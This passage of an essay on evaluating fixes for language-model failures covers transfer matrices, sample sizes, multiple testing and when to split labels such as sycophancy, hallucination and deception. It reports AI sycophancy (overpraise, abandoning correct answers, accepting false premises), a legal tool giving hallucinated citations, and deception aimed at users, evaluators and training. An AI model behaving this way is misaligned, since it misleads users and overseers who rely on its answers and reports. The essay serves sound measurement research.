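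If each version of the model answered 400 prompts per column, these would be the strongest claims the developer could make:

| Fix built on | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Abandoned answers | "In this model, the fix reduced abandoned answers by 24 points and acceptance of false assumptions by 10. We found no clear change in overpraise." |
| Overpraise | "In this model, the fix reduced overpraise by 20 points. It may have made the model accept false assumptions more often." |
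| False assumptions | "In this model, the fix reduced all three failures we tested, but the model also agreed less often with users who were right." |

None of the three fixes justifies the claim "reduces sycophancy". The fix for abandoned answers lowers the three failure rates by an average of 12 points, but almost none of that comes from overpraise, so the average makes the effect look broader than it is. The fix for false assumptions comes closest, but it may have just made the model more disagreeable. If the control had fallen by only 1 point, the developer could have claimed a reduction in three forms of sycophancy. A claim about sycophancy as a whole would also need evidence that these three forms cover it.

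A fix aimed at one subcategory can have large effects on others, which appear off the diagonal of the matrix. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) describes experiments that removed the internal directions associated with each of several subcategories of sycophancy, in three families of models. Removing one subcategory's directions reliably changed that behaviour, but it also changed the others substantially. The effect sizes varied between models, so one model's matrix is a poor guide to another's.

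### How many prompts each cell needs

A small test can easily miss transfer. If a failure rate falls from p₁ to p₂, the number of prompts needed for each version of the model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. From a starting rate of 40%, the formula gives:

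| Failure rate after the fix | Prompts for each version |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 80 |
| 30% | about 350 |
| 35% | about 1,470 |
| 38% | about 9,300 |

With 400 prompts, the developer in the example can expect to detect a 10-point fall but not a 2-point one. The 95% confidence interval for the 2-point fall runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 9. The result therefore supports "we found no clear change in overpraise" but not "the fix does not affect overpraise".

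Running the same prompts through both versions of a model can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. If a fix corrects 14% of replies and makes 4% wrong, the failure rate falls by 10 points, and about 140 prompts would be enough to detect the change. Grading errors increase the number needed. In Baez and colleagues' study, a human agreed with the automatic labels on 88% of a sample. If a grader marked 12% of failures as successes and 12% of successes as failures, a true fall of 10 points would be measured as 7.6, and the 350 prompts in the table would rise to about 640.

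### When a matrix has many cells

The example has 12 cells, including the controls. If none of the fixes had any effect and the cells were independent, testing each cell at the 5% level would give a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false positive. If a developer tested all 12 and announced the best result, that result could easily be due to chance.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of cells. Detecting a 10-point fall then takes about 620 prompts instead of 350. With the example's 400 prompts, the 10-point fall in false assumptions passes the stricter threshold, but the 8-point rise does not. The developer should still report the rise, because overlooking a real harm could be worse than investigating a false alarm.

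A claim that a fix reduces *every* subtype requires a significant result in all three failure cells. A chance result in one cell is not enough to support the claim, so each cell can be tested at the ordinary 5% threshold. But if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that all three do so is only 51% (0.8³). Raising that to 80% takes about 530 prompts per cell for a 10-point fall.

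*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) has a much larger table, which compares seven kinds of imaginative task with nine subtypes of hallucination across 79 models. With three versions of the analysis, that makes 189 cells. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about nine apparent findings. After a correction that tolerates 5% false discoveries, 23 cells remained significant, and in 22 of them, models that did the imaginative task well hallucinated less. The exception linked skill at drawing analogies to more unsupported detail. The researchers dismissed it because it was close to the threshold and had no plausible mechanism. That seems reasonable, since about one false finding in 23 would be expected at that rate. A reader who saw only this result, without the full count of cells, might have taken it as proof that creativity causes hallucination.

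### How finely to split a label

Philosophers of science have asked when a single category should become two. Neuroscientists often assume, without saying so, that if separate mechanisms produce what looked like one phenomenon, there are really two phenomena. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver, 2004) examines this rule. The standard example is memory. After surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of his brain, a patient known as H. M. could no longer retain new facts or events, but he could still learn new skills. Researchers concluded that memory for facts and memory for skills are different phenomena.

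Craver finds limits to the rule. A surgeon can damage one kidney without harming the other, but nobody concludes that there are two kinds of blood filtering. Likewise, eight parts of a model that each respond to a misleading hint are not eight kinds of sycophancy. Craver also cites the psychologist David Plaut's argument that damage can disrupt two kinds of memory independently even if they share one neural network. A double dissociation is therefore weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than people often assume.

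For someone choosing a fix, what happens when one mechanism changes may matter more than how many mechanisms there are. The interventionist approach, which the philosopher James Woodward helped develop, defines the effect of X on Y by how Y would differ if something changed X and affected Y in no other way. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) uses total cholesterol to show how a broad category can make such an effect unclear. In a hypothetical trial, patients whose diet gives them medium rather than high total cholesterol develop 20% less heart disease. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, with HDL, which protects against it, so the same total can carry very different risks. The trial therefore cannot establish what lowering "cholesterol" does.

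A total sycophancy score has the same problem. Two developers could each lower it by 20%, one by cutting compliments and the other by stopping the model from abandoning correct medical advice, but the consequences for users would be very different. Researchers should split a label when its parts have different causes, need different remedies or do different harm.

Whether two failures belong to the same subtype depends on the purpose of the classification. Dong points out that total cholesterol may be a good variable for studying another health outcome. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention always partly decides where one mechanism ends and another begins, and whether two mechanisms are of the same type. A developer who changes how training rewards guessing might treat invented birthdays and invented citations as one subtype, while a law firm that checks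 citations against a database has to separate them. Neither is wrong, but each should state the purpose of its classification.

### The costs of splitting

Each new distinction multiplies the amount of testing required. The grid that Shi and colleagues use to classify deception has 36 cells, or 108 if we also separate deception of users, evaluators and the training process. A full transfer matrix for the 36 cells would have 1,296 entries. At 350 prompts per entry, a developer would have to grade more than 450,000 replies from the modified models. Many of the rarer subtypes also don't have 350 known examples.

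Splitting a label can also produce two names for the same failure, and treating them as different failures is the jangle fallacy. To check for this, Desai and colleagues hid 20% of the models' results for each pair of benchmarks and predicted them in two ways, using either a single ability per model for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. If the single ability predicts the hidden results equally well, there is little reason to use two names. However, the method compares different models, so two failures that look the same in this check could still respond differently to a fix.

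A small pilot matrix can show which subtypes to merge. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Detectors worked very well on other datasets within their cluster but poorly on datasets outside it. A developer of sycophancy detectors might therefore start with two subtypes instead of eight. Deception datasets did not cluster as clearly, so merging subtypes might not work for them. The experiments used two small Llama models, and the clusters found with detectors may not apply to fixes.

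Some failures will fit more than one cell, or none, however carefully someone defines the cells. For example, the legal research tool's answer about Justice Ginsburg was both sycophantic and hallucinated. A column of unsorted failures from real use would help, because it would include mixed cases and kinds of failure that nobody had thought to define.

### Broad warnings and narrow claims of success

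Researchers can do all this and still use the broad words. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication" to "hallucination", and others have argued for "confabulation". Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term because "confabulation", in its clinical sense, describes only one of their subtypes. They recommend reporting the subtypes separately under that term.

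A broad word such as "hallucinate" also suits a warning better than a claim of success. "This chatbot can hallucinate, so check important facts" is true as long as any subtype remains. Most users could not tell which subtype they were looking at, but the advice is the same for an invented date and a misread document. The claim that the chatbot "no longer hallucinates" is true only if every subtype has gone. Users who believe it when it is false may stop checking, which can let errors into court filings and medical decisions, whereas an overly broad warning wastes some of their time.

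A warning can be too vague to help. The warning "AI models deceive their users" might make people look for hidden motives when the model lacks the facts. Adding an example, such as "the model may cite a real source that does not support its answer", helps people see what to check without implying that nothing else can go wrong.

### What existing checklists would have caught

Bean and colleagues turned their review of 445 benchmarks into a checklist with eight parts. Benchmark developers should:

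- define the phenomenon, list what the test leaves out and measure its components separately;
- keep unrelated skills from affecting the score;
- choose representative test items;
- explain the limits of any reused data;
- check whether models saw the items in training;
- justify the sample size and report uncertainty;
- analyse the errors;
- explain why the test measures what its name promises.

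They recommend publishing the answers in an appendix, with a reason for each item skipped.

Shi and colleagues' template is shorter and covers only deception, though they count sycophancy as a form of it. Users record what the model misrepresents, how it misleads, whether the deception is strategic and whom it targets. They also record whether the test varies the incentive to deceive and whether it separates dishonesty from ignorance. Separating the two is particularly useful for evaluating fixes, because a model that has merely learned more facts will make fewer false statements without becoming more honest.

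Both tools are for people who build benchmarks, not those who test fixes. The table applies them to problems from earlier sections, assuming someone had filled in the tools honestly.

| Problem | Bean and colleagues' checklist | Shi and colleagues' template |
|---|---|---|
| "Hallucination-free" citations to real cases that do not support the answer | Caught, by listing what the claim leaves out | Caught, because only fabrication would have a tick |
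| A bias score that partly measures reasoning | Caught, by controlling for unrelated skills | Outside its scope |
| A lie detector that works on one kind of lie and reverses on another | Caught, by scoring the components separately | Missed, because both kinds could get the same ticks |
| A sycophancy test that shares its definition with the training reward | Missed | Missed |
| A fix that also reduces justified agreement | No specific item | No specific item |

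Another weakness of the template is that it has separate checklists for topics and ways of misleading, so it doesn't show which combinations a benchmark tests. For example, a benchmark that tests for invented facts and undisclosed sources would get ticks for facts, sources, fabrication and omission. A reader could think it also tests for invented sources and omitted facts.

The checklist is more thorough, but Salaudeen and colleagues stress that validation is iterative and that no single checklist resolves every problem.

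A form for fixes would need a few additional entries:

- the model and subtype that the developer built the fix on, and how often the model failed beforehand;
- the effect on each subtype tested, with the number of prompts and a margin of error;
- the subtypes that nobody tested;
- the effect on the control behaviour;
- whether the same grader, or the same definition, guided both training and testing;
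- the exact sentence that will appear in the title or announcement.

The last entry matters because many readers will see only that sentence. Irpan and colleagues' title, "Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks", could have been "Consistency Training Reduces Jailbreaks and Agreement with Wrong Suggestions in Multiple-Choice Questions". The second title is longer, but someone who repeated it would describe what the researchers tested.
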